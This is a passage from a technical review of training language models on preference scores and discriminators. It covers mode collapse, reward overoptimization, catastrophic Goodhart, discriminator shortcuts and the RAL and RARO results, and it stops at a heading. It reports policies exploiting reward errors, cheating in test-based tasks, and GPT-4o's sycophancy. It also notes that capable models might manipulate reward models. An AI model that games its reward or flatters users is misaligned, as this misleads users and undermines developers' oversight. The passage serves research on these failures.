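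These figures are weaker evidence about RLHF because the DPO stages used pairs ranked by which model wrote them or judged by GPT models, and the reinforcement learning used verifiers with no KL penalty. Other work attributes the loss of variety to the preference stage. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a finding by Liu that fine-tuning preserved variety while DPO reduced it, and that after alignment, 40% to 79% of questions on a truthfulness test produced answers with only one meaning. Differences in the breadth of the demonstrations probably explain much of the disagreement. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* also found that some models start out more varied than their target, and that fine-tuning can correct either too much or too little variety.

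Measuring only the variety of wording can miss the loss. On story prompts, the Think version's variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 on one scale, while its variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20, so its stories used different words for similar content. A judge preferred these stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. The models trained only by reinforcement learning kept nearly all their variety in stories but won only about half of these comparisons.

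### Text GANs and what has changed

Early attempts to train text generators against discriminators appeared to produce better samples than ordinary likelihood training, which raises the probability of each next word in human text. *Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia and Larochelle, 2018) showed that many of these comparisons measured quality and ignored variety. Changing a language model's sampling temperature, which sharpens or flattens its probabilities, trades one for the other. In the toy case, halving the temperature squares the demonstrators' probabilities and rescales them, which raises A from 60% to 78% without any training. When the temperature was varied, likelihood-trained models beat the GANs across the whole range of quality and variety.

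Caccia and Larochelle found that training a policy without practice on its own output did less harm than the difficulties of training a GAN on sequences of words. This also weakens the argument that discriminators are better because they give the policy that practice.

*Training language GANs from Scratch* (2019) narrowed the gap. Its GAN did slightly better than likelihood training on one measure that combines quality and variety, but the likelihood-trained model seemed more varied on another measure.

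Tests of GAIL on simulated robots provide little evidence about variety. Ho and Ermon reported average scores, and a robot that always runs the same way can score as well as one with several gaits. Ghasemipour and colleagues trained simulated arms to visit specified places with the right frequencies, which shows that this kind of training can match a spread-out target. But an arm could do this by repeating one long movement, so the result doesn't establish that the arm moves differently from one attempt to the next.

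Current discriminator methods for language start from pretrained models that already write fluently, use language models as discriminators, and have better results on variety. VARL's stories were more varied than those from training on a judge alone, and GAPT restored most of the chord variety that reinforcement learning had removed. GAPT's pretrained model was more varied than real songs, and the discriminator brought variety closer to that of real songs. These comparisons show that adding a discriminator helps when training on a score. They don't repeat Caccia and Larochelle's test, which here would mean comparing discriminator training with fine-tuning over a range of temperatures.

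### The oyster abstracts

In a recent example, Bou and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write abstracts of research papers. The prompt asked for a plausible abstract without naming a field, but the 5,000 reference abstracts were all medical or biomedical, so the model had to learn the field from its reward.

In one version, the reward came from a frozen judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, which compared each generated abstract with a random real one and had to identify the real one. The policy earned 1 if the judge chose wrongly and 0 otherwise. The reward rose steadily, but after 2,000 steps, 125 of 128 abstracts were about the effects of microplastics on Pacific oysters. The wording still varied, but two randomly chosen examples both describe 28 days of exposure and oysters with an average shell length of 57.2 millimetres. The topic was also in the wrong field, because the evaluation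 counted environmental toxicology as outside biomedicine, although the judge's prompt stated that the real abstracts were biomedical.

In the other version, the reward was an estimate of D from a 14-billion-parameter judge trained alongside the policy. Variety fell at first, then returned to roughly its starting level, and nearly all the abstracts became biomedical.

A judge that scores one abstract at a time can't detect that the policy has written 124 others like it, and an abstract about oysters may look plausible beside a real paper. The co-trained judge also received abstracts one at a time, but it would have learned from its training batches that oysters were a sign that the policy had written the abstract.

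The experiment doesn't show that a trained preference model would lead to the same collapse. The frozen judge was a general-purpose language model following a prompt, not one trained on comparisons of abstracts. The two versions also used different judge models and different kinds of reward, one of them all-or-nothing. A frozen copy of the 14-billion-parameter judge would have been a cleaner comparison. Bou and colleagues also describe the recovery relative to the policy's initial variety, which may differ from that of the real abstracts.

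### Restoring variety while keeping a score

Developers who want to keep a preference score can change how training uses it. GX-Chen and colleagues' method, MARA, treats all answers above a quality threshold as equally good and adds a bonus for answers the anchor rarely gives. In the toy case, if A and B both pass the threshold and β is 0.5, B gets a bonus of 0.5 × ln(0.6/0.3), or 0.35. The optimal policy then gives A and B equally often. In the two-number task, many MARA runs produced 1 and 2 in nearly equal shares.

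One drawback of the threshold is that MARA no longer favours an excellent answer over one that is merely good enough. Results were also less clear for open-ended chat. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with MARA scored higher on a second reward model than models trained in the usual ways, and its wording was more varied. But its score for variety in meaning did not improve and stayed below the untrained model's. Since the bonus depends on the probability of the exact text, it may partly reward unusual phrasing.

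*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes dividing each answer's reward by the policy's current probability of giving that answer. An answer's reward then falls as the policy gives it more often, much as it does with a refitted discriminator. The policy ends up giving answers in proportion to their original rewards, so an answer that scores 2 appears twice as often as one that scores 1. *Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) instead spreads the policy's probability as widely as possible while keeping quality above a set minimum.

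Changing the direction of the KL penalty seems less promising. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the optimal policy under a forward-KL penalty can also be concentrated on a narrow set of outputs. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) used the forward KL to limit each policy update and found that learning was steadier but final performance was lower.

Other remedies change the comparisons. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes DivPO, which selects training pairs to preserve good but rare answers. *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (2026) discusses versions of DPO that allow ties, so neither of two equally good answers has to be labelled better. Its own method, for AI agents, keeps several successful courses of action.

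Zhang and colleagues change the prompt rather than the training. For example, the user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, instead of asking for one joke. In creative writing, this increased variety by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 compared with asking directly, though the user has to know the technique. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that developers can't fix the collapse after training, because making the Think models answer without reasoning didn't restore variety. But that experiment rules out only one change to how the model generates answers, so it doesn't contradict Zhang and colleagues' result.

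### When lost variety matters for safety

Some of the lost variety is wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues separated this from the loss of correct answers by measuring variety among correct answers only. Removing wrong answers accounted for about 62% of the loss on one set of programming problems, but on a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the loss remained among correct answers. Where any correct answer will do, narrowing is usually harmless. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) got better results in mathematics with the reverse KL than with the forward KL, probably because the forward KL kept too much randomness. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) adds that an unusual solution can be risky or costly even if it passes the check.

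Narrowing can still hurt on problems the model hasn't solved. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that when reinforcement learning reduced the variety of a model's answers to questions it could solve, the model also tried fewer different answers to questions it couldn't.

The safety concern is greatest when people reasonably disagree, because training can turn a small majority among raters into near-unanimity in the policy. If 55% of raters prefer one of two views and the anchor expresses both equally often, the fitted scores differ by only 0.2, but the optimal policy expresses the majority view 88% of the time when β is 0.1 and 98% of the time when β is 0.05. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) makes the related point that mode collapse amplifies biases already present in the data. Matching a representative set of demonstrations would keep the minority view,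 but also harmful minority behaviour.

A narrow default is less worrying if users can still ask for something else. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested whether users can. They trained models towards one side of six cultural differences, such as individualism against collectivism, using questions about everyday decisions. The models soon chose the trained side by default, even on topics absent from training. With further training, they also became worse at following explicit instructions to take the other side. This happened with supervised fine-tuning, DPO and RLHF, and the effect was stronger with weaker KL penalties.

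Most of these failures occurred because the models could no longer reliably tell which answer expressed the view described in the prompt, not because they refused. This loss could also make it harder for developers to correct a model's behaviour through instructions. The training was deliberately one-sided, so the size of the effect in ordinary assistants is unknown. Further fine-tuning on recognizing the two views restored much of this ability and mostly left the default unchanged.

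Dierking and colleagues also propose a way to prevent the default from collapsing. Developers specify how often each view should appear, and training maximizes the preference score while keeping the policy close to those proportions. In theory, this changes only the balance between views, and the best distribution of answers within each view stays the same as under RLHF. Developers must also decide which questions deserve more than one view.

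## How each kind of reward is exploited

A policy can exploit a reward only where the reward is wrong. Preference models and discriminators both contain errors because they are fitted to limited data, and reinforcement learning tends to exploit these errors. Loss of variety is a separate problem, since it can occur even when the reward is accurate.

Suppose the true quality of answers has a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model adds an independent error of the same size. Answers that it scores at 3 then have an average true quality of only 1.5. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) calls this regressional Goodhart, after the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The policy is worse than its score suggests, but an answer scored at 4 is still better on average than one scored at 3, so further training still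 helps.

Quality falls only if the reward model's errors are worse among the highest-scoring outputs than elsewhere. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model may learn that longer is always better. The policy then writes answers longer than any the raters compared, and these are no better. Gao and colleagues call this extremal Goodhart and think it caused most of the declines they measured.

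### Measuring overoptimization

Measuring these declines with human raters would take a very large number of judgements, so Gao and colleagues instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters from Ouyang and colleagues' project and treated its score, the gold score, as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimized a policy against a proxy and recorded both the proxy score and the gold score.

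They optimized in two ways. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers from an unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself, in most of these runs without a KL penalty. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score went on rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fit the gold score well:

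best-of-n: d × (α – βd)

reinforcement learning: d × (α – β ln d)

Here α describes the early gain and β describes how quickly errors reduce it. With reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks when d is exp(α/β – 1) and returns to its starting level when the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. If α is 1 and β is 0.4, the score peaks at 1.8 when the KL divergence is 20 and returns to zero at a divergence of 148. Beyond that, the policy is worse than before training.

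The formulas are fitted curves with no theory behind them, and the second can't be right near d = 0 because its slope there is infinite. But Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then used it to predict results up to n = 60,000, which is a fairly demanding test.

Larger reward models were harder to exploit. With reinforcement learning, α hardly depended on the reward model's size, while β fell smoothly as the reward model grew. In the example, reducing β from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from a KL divergence of 20 to 106 and raises its height from 1.8 to 3.1. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, the reward models were little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from the training because it started out better, and its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller policy's.

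In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty made the policy stop closer to its starting point but did not raise the gold score at any given distance. They compare its effect to stopping training early, and warn that this result may depend on their settings.

The experiment measures only the gap between the proxy and its labels. People's labels can also differ from what they want, as when evaluators approved of a robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object. A gold model that made the same mistake would have counted that as a success.

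### What later work changed

DPO is still prone to overoptimization, although it has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements as the gold score and found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods. The formula's typical error was half that of a simple quadratic curve. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate but didn't reduce overoptimization, and may have made it worse.

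Gao and colleagues also used their formula to predict the benefit of refitting the reward model. If developers divide the same total distance into k rounds, each with a new reward model, the final gold score should rise by βd ln k. Going from one round to two adds 0.69βd, but going from three to four adds only 0.29βd. Wolf and colleagues later found that progress levelled off after about three rounds. This roughly fits the formula, although under the formula the gains shrink without ever stopping.

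The effect of the amount of data was harder to describe. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose a formula for it. They assume that the true quality of answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and prove that no policy can improve on its starting point by more than

σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

where K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Both limits come from the fact that the best of n draws from a normal distribution is about σ√(2 ln n) above the average. A KL budget of K allows roughly a choice among exp(K) answers. M comparisons provide information about at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant.

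If p is 0.01, a thousand comparisons limit the gain to 2.5σ and a million limit it to 4.5σ. The KL divergence worth allowing also grows slowly, by about 0.7 each time the number of comparisons doubles.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the rater and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √(ln M) fitted the best gold score with an R² of 0.992. Plain ln M fitted almost as well (0.990), so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the square root. They selected or reweighted stored answers instead of training a policy, so nobody has yet tested the formula with reinforcement learning. The theorem also limits the gain but doesn't explain the decline. Its proof that the limit is nearly achievable uses an ideal proxy, equal to the expected quality given the comparisons,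 and maximizing such a proxy can't lower expected quality.

A checker's errors can also do more harm when they favour the same wrong answer on every question. In theory, the optimal policy under a KL penalty keeps the anchor's ratio of right to wrong answers when both earn the same reward. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, tested whether real training does this. They trained a tiny language model on 64 multiplication questions with a faulty checker that accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer to each question. Before training, wrong answers made up about 13% of accepted answers. Training reduced that share to 2.5% when each question had its own wrong answer, but the share ended at 16% when all the questions had the same one, although the checker's error rate was the same.

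The questions affect each other because the model uses the same weights for all of them. Rewarding a wrong answer on one question makes it more likely on all the others, and rejecting it makes it less likely. The 16% figure is unstable, since one of the ten runs reached 56% and the median was 11%. But at a higher learning rate, the shared error grew by 60 percentage points on average.

This checker was a program, not a learned reward, and the model was far smaller than any chatbot. The result is still worrying for learned rewards because their typical errors, such as overrating length or flattery, probably apply to a large share of prompts. The result also suggests which errors to fix first. Li and colleagues compared two repairs that removed the same number of the checker's errors, and the model's true accuracy differed by up to 38 percentage points between them.

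### Catastrophic Goodhart

The KL penalty lowers a policy's score when it often gives unusual answers. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this may not be enough to prevent exploitation if a few answers have enormous rewards. The result depends on how quickly extreme rewards become rare. A reward distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of a reward above t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows, and light-tailed otherwise, as with the normal distribution.

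A policy could behave like its anchor, except that with probability 10/t it gives an answer with a reward above t. These answers would add at least 10 to its average reward. The table shows the policy's KL divergence from the anchor for two kinds of reward. In the heavy-tailed case, the anchor's rewards exceed t with probability 1/t³, and in the light-tailed case with probability exp(–t).

| t | Probability of an extreme answer | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
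|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.0001 | 0.002 | 10.0 |

With a heavy tail, the policy can get the same gain in reward while staying very close to its anchor, by giving rarer and more extreme answers. If true quality is light-tailed, a policy this close to its anchor can hardly be better than the anchor, so nearly all of the extra reward must be error. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. The χ² divergence that Laidlaw and colleagues recommend would penalize such a policy heavily. It is about 100,000 for the heavy-tailed policy in the second row.

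The theorem shows that such policies exist, not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think training would more likely increase both the reward and the KL divergence. They also prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises true quality without limit.

In a test for heavy tails, two open reward models scored tens of thousands of token sequences, some random and some written by a chat model. The rewards appeared light-tailed, apart from one ambiguous case with random text. If the chat model gave the highest-reward sequence found in a separate search 1% of the time, its KL divergence would be about 13 and its average reward would rise by only about 0.02.

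Light tails don't explain the declines that Gao and colleagues found. Kwa and colleagues suspect that a reward model's errors aren't independent of an answer's quality, because the features that make the model overrate an answer also tend to make the answer bad. They can't rule out that OpenAI's reward models had heavier tails, or that a better search would find heavy tails in open models too.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) tests a penalty based on a different measure, the Rényi divergence. It had to use artificially heavy-tailed rewards, because widely used open reward models still look roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts. Catastrophic Goodhart is therefore mainly a concern for future rewards. A reward with an upper limit, such as D, avoids it, but a limit can introduce another error. For example, capping a trading program's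 rewards would remove its incentive to avoid a huge loss.

### A flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI began withdrawing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, three days after releasing it. OpenAI said the updated model was sycophantic, flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive actions.

In one model update, OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other changes. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believed the changes together had weakened its main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. The standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

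In this case the ratings themselves were misleading, which could not happen in Gao and colleagues' experiments because their labels were correct by definition. A larger reward model trained on more ratings would have predicted more accurately which answers users liked, so it might have encouraged even more flattery. The case doesn't show how much of the problem came from the ratings, because OpenAI had changed several things at once.

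### Shortcuts in discriminators

A discriminator learns any feature that separates the demonstrations from the policy's output, even one unrelated to the task. Suppose that 90% of demonstrations use headings but only 10% of the policy's answers do, and that 95% of demonstrations are correct compared with 80% of the policy's answers. If the two features are independent, adding headings raises the best discriminator's logit by 4.4, while correcting a wrong answer raises it by only 1.6. The policy can therefore gain almost three times as much reward by adding headings as by correcting a wrong answer, and adding headings is probably easier to learn.

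Refitting the discriminator makes this problem temporary. Once the policy uses headings in 90% of its answers, they add no reward, while a correct answer is still worth 1.6 more than a wrong one. With a frozen discriminator, headings would keep their value however common they became, as length did with the frozen discriminators in GAD and PARED.

Refitting the discriminator doesn't help if it relies on a feature the policy can't copy. Suppose people recorded demonstrations for a robot arm in one room and the robot practises in another. The discriminator can recognize the room from the background, so the robot gets a low reward whatever it does. The discriminator is almost always right about where each recording came from, but its reward contains hardly any information about the task.

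In 2019, Konrad Zolna and colleagues proposed a remedy called task-relevant adversarial imitation learning. Developers choose images that should contain no information about the task, such as the first frames of each recording, before the arm has done anything. If the discriminator can distinguish demonstrations from practice in these frames, it must be using something irrelevant, so training penalizes it whenever it does better than chance on them. Arms trained this way learned to handle objects from camera images and human demonstrations, and clearly outperformed those trained with GAIL or plain copying.

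Damani and colleagues' feature map addresses the same problem by removing irrelevant details from the discriminator's input. Zolna and colleagues' method leaves that input unchanged, so nobody has to list the irrelevant details, but it can suppress only those that appear in the chosen frames. For instance, if the human operators move more smoothly than the robot, the difference appears only after those frames, and the discriminator can still use it.

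### Rewards that pay for time

A policy can also exploit the formula that turns D into a reward, even if the discriminator makes no mistakes. The main example, which Kostrikov and colleagues pointed out in 2018, is that the reward's sign affects how long an episode lasts.

Suppose that a robot has to walk to a goal, where the episode ends, and that an expert takes 20 steps. The table gives the total reward for four kinds of behaviour, ignoring discounting:

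| Behaviour | Steps | D at each step | –log(1 – D) | log D | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walks like the expert | 20 | 0.5 | 13.9 | –13.9 | 0 |
| Walks clumsily to the goal | 20 | 0.3 | 7.1 | –24.1 | –16.9 |
| Wanders without arriving | 100 | 0.2 | 22.3 | –160.9 | –138.6 |
| Falls over at once | 2 | 0.01 | 0.02 | –9.2 | –9.2 |

Wandering earns more than perfect imitation when the reward is –log(1 – D), and falling over earns more than perfect imitation when it is log D. With the logit as the reward, perfect imitation earns the most, but a robot that can walk only clumsily still earns more by falling, so it may never learn to walk well.

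Refitting the discriminator only partly corrects the positive reward. If wandering becomes common and its D falls to 0.05, 100 steps of it earn 5.1, less than clumsy walking. But the reward for each step can't fall below zero, and a robot that wanders for 1,000 steps still earns 51.

Kostrikov and colleagues solved this by treating the end of an episode as a state with its own learned reward, which the policy keeps receiving after the episode ends. A robot that falls early then spends many steps in the end state when the expert would still be walking, and the discriminator can detect this.

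Developers can also give every episode the same length. Chirra and colleagues fixed the length for simulated robots, and the logit did slightly better than GAIL's reward. For small arcade games, fixed lengths made performance much worse, so they let the games end normally. The logit and log D both did poorly in those games, probably because their mostly negative rewards encouraged the policy to end the game.

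### Preference scorers and discriminators for images

Image generation offers a more direct comparison of the two kinds of reward. In *The Image as Its Own Reward*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained the image generator Stable Diffusion 3 by reinforcement learning. Their preference reward was PickScore, a model trained on people's choices between images. PickScore tends to favour certain visual features, such as oversaturated colours, and gives low scores to many good images.

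One version of the training kept PickScore frozen. A second used images from a stronger generator, Qwen-Image, as references. If the policy's images scored higher on average than the references, the scores were considered suspicious, and the last two layers of PickScore's image network were retrained to tell the two sets apart. This turned the preference model into a discriminator. A third version used a discriminator from the start. This was a small classifier on top of DINO, a general-purpose vision model, and it judged both the whole image and random patches of it.

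| Training | PickScore |
|---|---|
| None | 21.70 |
| Fine-tuning on the references | 21.60 |
| Frozen PickScore with a KL penalty | 21.84 |
| Frozen PickScore | 22.82 |
| Refitted PickScore | 22.78 |
| DINO discriminator | 21.90 |

The refitted version kept almost all of the gain in PickScore, and 70% of the time human judges preferred its image quality to that of the frozen version. The frozen version's images were worse in quality than the untrained generator's, which shows that it had exploited the reward. Refitting reduced this exploitation but didn't remove it, because the judges still found the refitted version's image quality lower than the untrained generator's, although they preferred its aesthetics 72.6% of the time. Each comparison covered 100 prompts, with three expert judgements per prompt.

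Training with the DINO discriminator hardly raised PickScore, but the judges preferred the resulting generator's image quality to that of the version trained on frozen PickScore 93.5% of the time. They preferred its aesthetics to the untrained generator's 72.4% of the time. Training also improved skills that the discriminator didn't directly reward, such as rendering text, where accuracy rose from 0.59 to 0.69.

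The DINO version also had a different vision model, references from a stronger generator and a reward that kept changing, so the 93.5% does not measure the advantage of discriminators over preference models in general. A fairer comparison is with a version rewarded for a fixed measure of similarity to the references, also computed by DINO. The discriminator won by less here, with 66.3% for quality and 75.2% for aesthetics. Mao and colleagues also trained with a program that checks the text in an image. They couldn't refit the program, so they added a reward for similarity to a reference image. Text accuracy stayed at 0.91, and judges preferred the look of the images 85.3% of the time. Good references therefore seem to provide part of the benefit even without a discriminator.

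*AdaGen* (2026) reports a similar pattern, mostly from inspecting images by eye. It trained a small policy to control the settings of frozen image generators. Training with a preference scorer as the reward led to images in similar styles, while a refitted discriminator gave a better balance of quality and variety. Training on FID, a standard measure of how far a set of generated images is from a set of real ones, achieved a good score of 2.56, but the images could still look poor. A policy can therefore exploit a fixed measure of resemblance to real images as well as a fixed measure of preference.

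### How far the damage goes

A frozen preference score doesn't fall when an exploit becomes common, so only the KL penalty or the developers' decision to stop limits the damage. Mao and colleagues' trigger for refitting could also warn of exploits in other preference rewards with little extra work. If the policy's outputs score higher than excellent references, developers should check those outputs by hand, although the policy may really have become better than the references.

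A refitted discriminator stops rewarding a trick once the policy uses it much more often than the demonstrators do, as probably happened with VARL's cheating. The trick can still do harm before then, and refitting doesn't protect against faults that leave no trace in the discriminator's input. Suppose a discriminator receives programs as text and can't tell whether they work. If 95% of the demonstrations work but only 60% of the policy's programs do, the discriminator may still do no better than chance, which is also the result when the policy matches the demonstrations perfectly. A rater might miss the same fault by only reading the programs, but would find it by running them.

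A discriminator used alone gives the policy no incentive to adopt a fault that the discriminator can't detect. The danger is greater when developers combine the discriminator with a score that rewards the fault, because refitting the discriminator removes only the exploits it can detect. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that their curves might not hold for models that could. A more capable policy might also find more exploits that a discriminator can't detect.

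## How much competence resemblance can teach

A refitted discriminator lowers the reward for anything the policy does much more often than the demonstrators, including doing the task well. A policy that matches its demonstrators exactly gives answers that are, on average, only as good as theirs. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, attribute this limit to the fact that inverse reinforcement learning usually looks for a reward that makes the demonstrator appear nearly optimal. If the demonstrator plays badly, the learned reward favours playing badly. *Teaching LLM to be Persuasive* (2025) similarly describes fine-tuning as capped by the quality of its data.

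The ceiling on competence depends on the whole set of demonstrations, though, not on any one person. Developers can collect answers from specialists in many fields and discard the bad ones. A policy that matched the remaining answers could do better across all those fields than any one of the people who wrote them.

A second objection is that the policy may never reach the ceiling, because style is easier to learn than substance. Damani and colleagues point out that the small size of a human bug fix is easy to see, while its correctness is only implicit. This would explain why training on VARL's discriminator alone didn't make the fixes more accurate.

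Bou and colleagues reply that the contest between policy and discriminator can act as a curriculum. Once the policy has copied the style of the examples, style stops affecting the reward, as with the headings in the previous section, and the discriminator has to find deeper differences. How much the policy can learn this way depends on whether the discriminator can find them.

Suppose all the reference answers to some multiplication problems are correct, and the policy is right 20% of the time. A discriminator that could check the whole product would work as a verifier, giving wrong answers a D of 0 and right ones 1/(1 + 0.2), or 0.83. Now suppose it can check only the last digit, which the policy gets right 40% of the time. Every answer with the right last digit then gets 1/(1 + 0.4), or 0.71, even if the other digits are wrong. Once the policy always gets the last digit right, all its answers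 get 0.5, and it learns nothing more until the discriminator can check something else.

### Learning from final answers

Bou and colleagues tested their reply with RAL (reinforced adversarial learning), the method that kept its variety in the oyster comparison. The policy reasons, then gives a final answer. A separate language model, the judge, receives the question and the final answer but not the reasoning. It outputs a single token, A for a reference answer or B for a generated one. The policy's only reward is the probability the judge gives to A. Badly formatted answers get zero reward, and the judge doesn't train on them because they might contain stray reasoning that reveals their source. As in VARL, the judge skips updates when its recent accuracy is too high.

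They chose three tasks for which checkers exist, and used the checkers to measure accuracy but not to train RAL. A 0.6-billion-parameter policy multiplied pairs of four-digit numbers. A 1.7-billion-parameter policy worked on Countdown-Code, the arithmetic puzzle with an editable test file from the VARL experiments. An 8-billion-parameter policy had to work out a molecule's chemical formula from a line of text that encodes its structure. The table shows the share of held-out problems that each policy solved:

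| Training | Multiplication | Countdown-Code | Chemical formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the references | 0.005 | 0.449 | 0.945 |
| Verifier | 0.938 | 0.858 | 0.679 |
| Verifier multiplied by judge | 0.925 | 0.854 | 0.776 |
| RAL, judge as large as the policy | 0.861 | 0.718 | 0.773 |
| RAL, largest judge | 0.949 | 0.878 | 0.816 |

With a large enough judge, RAL matched verifier training on the first two tasks, where its small leads are within the margins of error. Bou and colleagues also trained RAL for longer than the verifier baselines and reported each model's best held-out score, which slightly favours longer runs.

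RAL's lead over the verifier was much larger for chemical formulas, but plain fine-tuning beat both, so the task didn't need reinforcement learning. Bou and colleagues suggest that the verifier often gave the policy nothing to learn from. The training algorithm compares eight answers to each problem, and if all eight are wrong, they get the same reward. A policy that is right 10% of the time would get all eight wrong on 43% of problems. The judge can still score a nearly right answer higher. This can't be the whole explanation, because multiplying the verifier's reward by the judge's score also gives every wrong answer zero, yet that did as well as a judge of the same size alone.

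Fine-tuning failed almost completely at multiplication, but this is weak evidence about imitation in general. The references contained only the products, so the fine-tuned model had to give an eight-digit answer without any working. Demonstrations that included the working would have made a stronger baseline.

Judge size mattered most on Countdown-Code. Policies trained with smaller judges stopped improving or got worse, while the policy trained with a 14-billion-parameter judge did almost as well as the one trained with a verifier. The policy trained with a 32-billion-parameter judge overtook the verifier-trained policy after about 4,000 steps. Larger judges' scores also followed the size of the policy's errors more closely. In multiplication, the judge's accuracy at telling the two sources apart fell almost to chance, but its scores still tended to be lower for answers further from the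 correct one.

These are strong results for a reward learned from examples, but the judge had more help than "reference answers alone" suggests. A program computed the products, and Bou and colleagues kept GPT-5.5's Countdown-Code solutions only if they passed a checker, so the references contained no mistakes. The judge's prompt also described a correct reference, including all the rules of the puzzle, so the judge only had to learn how to check whether an answer fit that description. The policy also couldn't make much progress by copying the references' style, because a number or a formula leaves little room for style.

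### Why VARL's discriminator taught less

Training on VARL's discriminator alone also did little to improve accuracy on Countdown-Code. RAL succeeded on nearly the same puzzle, so the type of task can't fully explain the difference in their results.

Judge size doesn't fully explain it either. VARL's discriminators were as large as the policies they trained, but RAL's judge was also no larger than its policy, and RAL still scored 0.718 on Countdown-Code, well above fine-tuning.

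Training length is a more likely cause. Damani and colleagues went through their 15,000 puzzles once, at 128 per step, or about 117 steps and 120,000 answers from the policy. RAL's policy had produced about 2 million answers by the time it overtook the verifier baselines. If the judge can't reward correctness until the policy's answers match the demonstrations in manner, a short run may end before it reaches that point. One in ten of VARL's demonstrations also contained cheating, and its discriminator started with an untrained output layer, whereas RAL's judge answered a question in words and could use arithmetic it had already learned.

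The difficulty of judging bug fixes probably matters as well. Checking that four numbers combine to make a target takes one short calculation, but predicting whether a program will pass its tests can require tracing it on many inputs. A longer run with a larger judge might still work, but neither paper includes one for bug fixing.

### A critic that compares answers

RARO (relativistic adversarial reasoning optimization), which Cai and colleagues introduced in 2025, makes the discriminator's task easier. Its critic receives an expert's answer and the policy's answer to the same question, reasons about them, and either labels one as the expert's or declares a tie. The same language model serves as both critic and policy.

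Cai and colleagues had the critic compare answers because a critic that judges single answers has to guess once the policy is good, and its guesses make the reward noisy. In the mathematical tasks, the critic earns 1 for picking correctly and 0.55 for a tie, so it does best to declare a tie whenever it is less than 55% sure. The policy earns 1 if the critic picks its answer and 0.6 for a tie. By about step 150, the critic was declaring a tie in around 70% of cases.

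They tested RARO on a version of Countdown in which four numbers have to make 24, and on DeepMath, a collection of general mathematics problems. The table gives accuracy in percent:

| Task | Policy size | Fine-tuning | RARO | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 1.5B | 40.7 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
| DeepMath | 1.5B | 35.7 | 41.3 | 50.9 |
| DeepMath | 3B | 39.0 | 49.1 | 55.8 |
| DeepMath | 7B | 42.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |

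RARO came closest to verifier training on Countdown, where checking an answer is much easier than finding one, but stayed 7 to 10 points behind it on DeepMath, where checking often means solving the problem again. This fits the view that a policy trained on resemblance learns only what the critic can check. When Cai and colleagues stopped the critic from reasoning, it declared a tie every time, and the smallest policy's DeepMath accuracy fell to 35.9%, about the same as with fine-tuning.

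RARO's critic learned something about correctness. Cai and colleagues used it to judge a knockout tournament among 16 of the 7-billion-parameter policy's answers to each DeepMath problem, and accuracy rose from 57.8% to 68.4%. The policy wrote all 16 answers, so the critic couldn't have chosen better ones by recognizing who wrote them. RARO's critic is always the same size as its policy, and RAL's results suggest that a larger critic might narrow the gap with the verifier.

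RARO's results were weaker in poetry, which has no verifier. GPT-5 preferred the largest policy's poems to published human ones 25% of the time. This was higher than the 5.9% after fine-tuning, but well below the 50% expected if its poems fully matched the human ones.

### Convincing grant proposals

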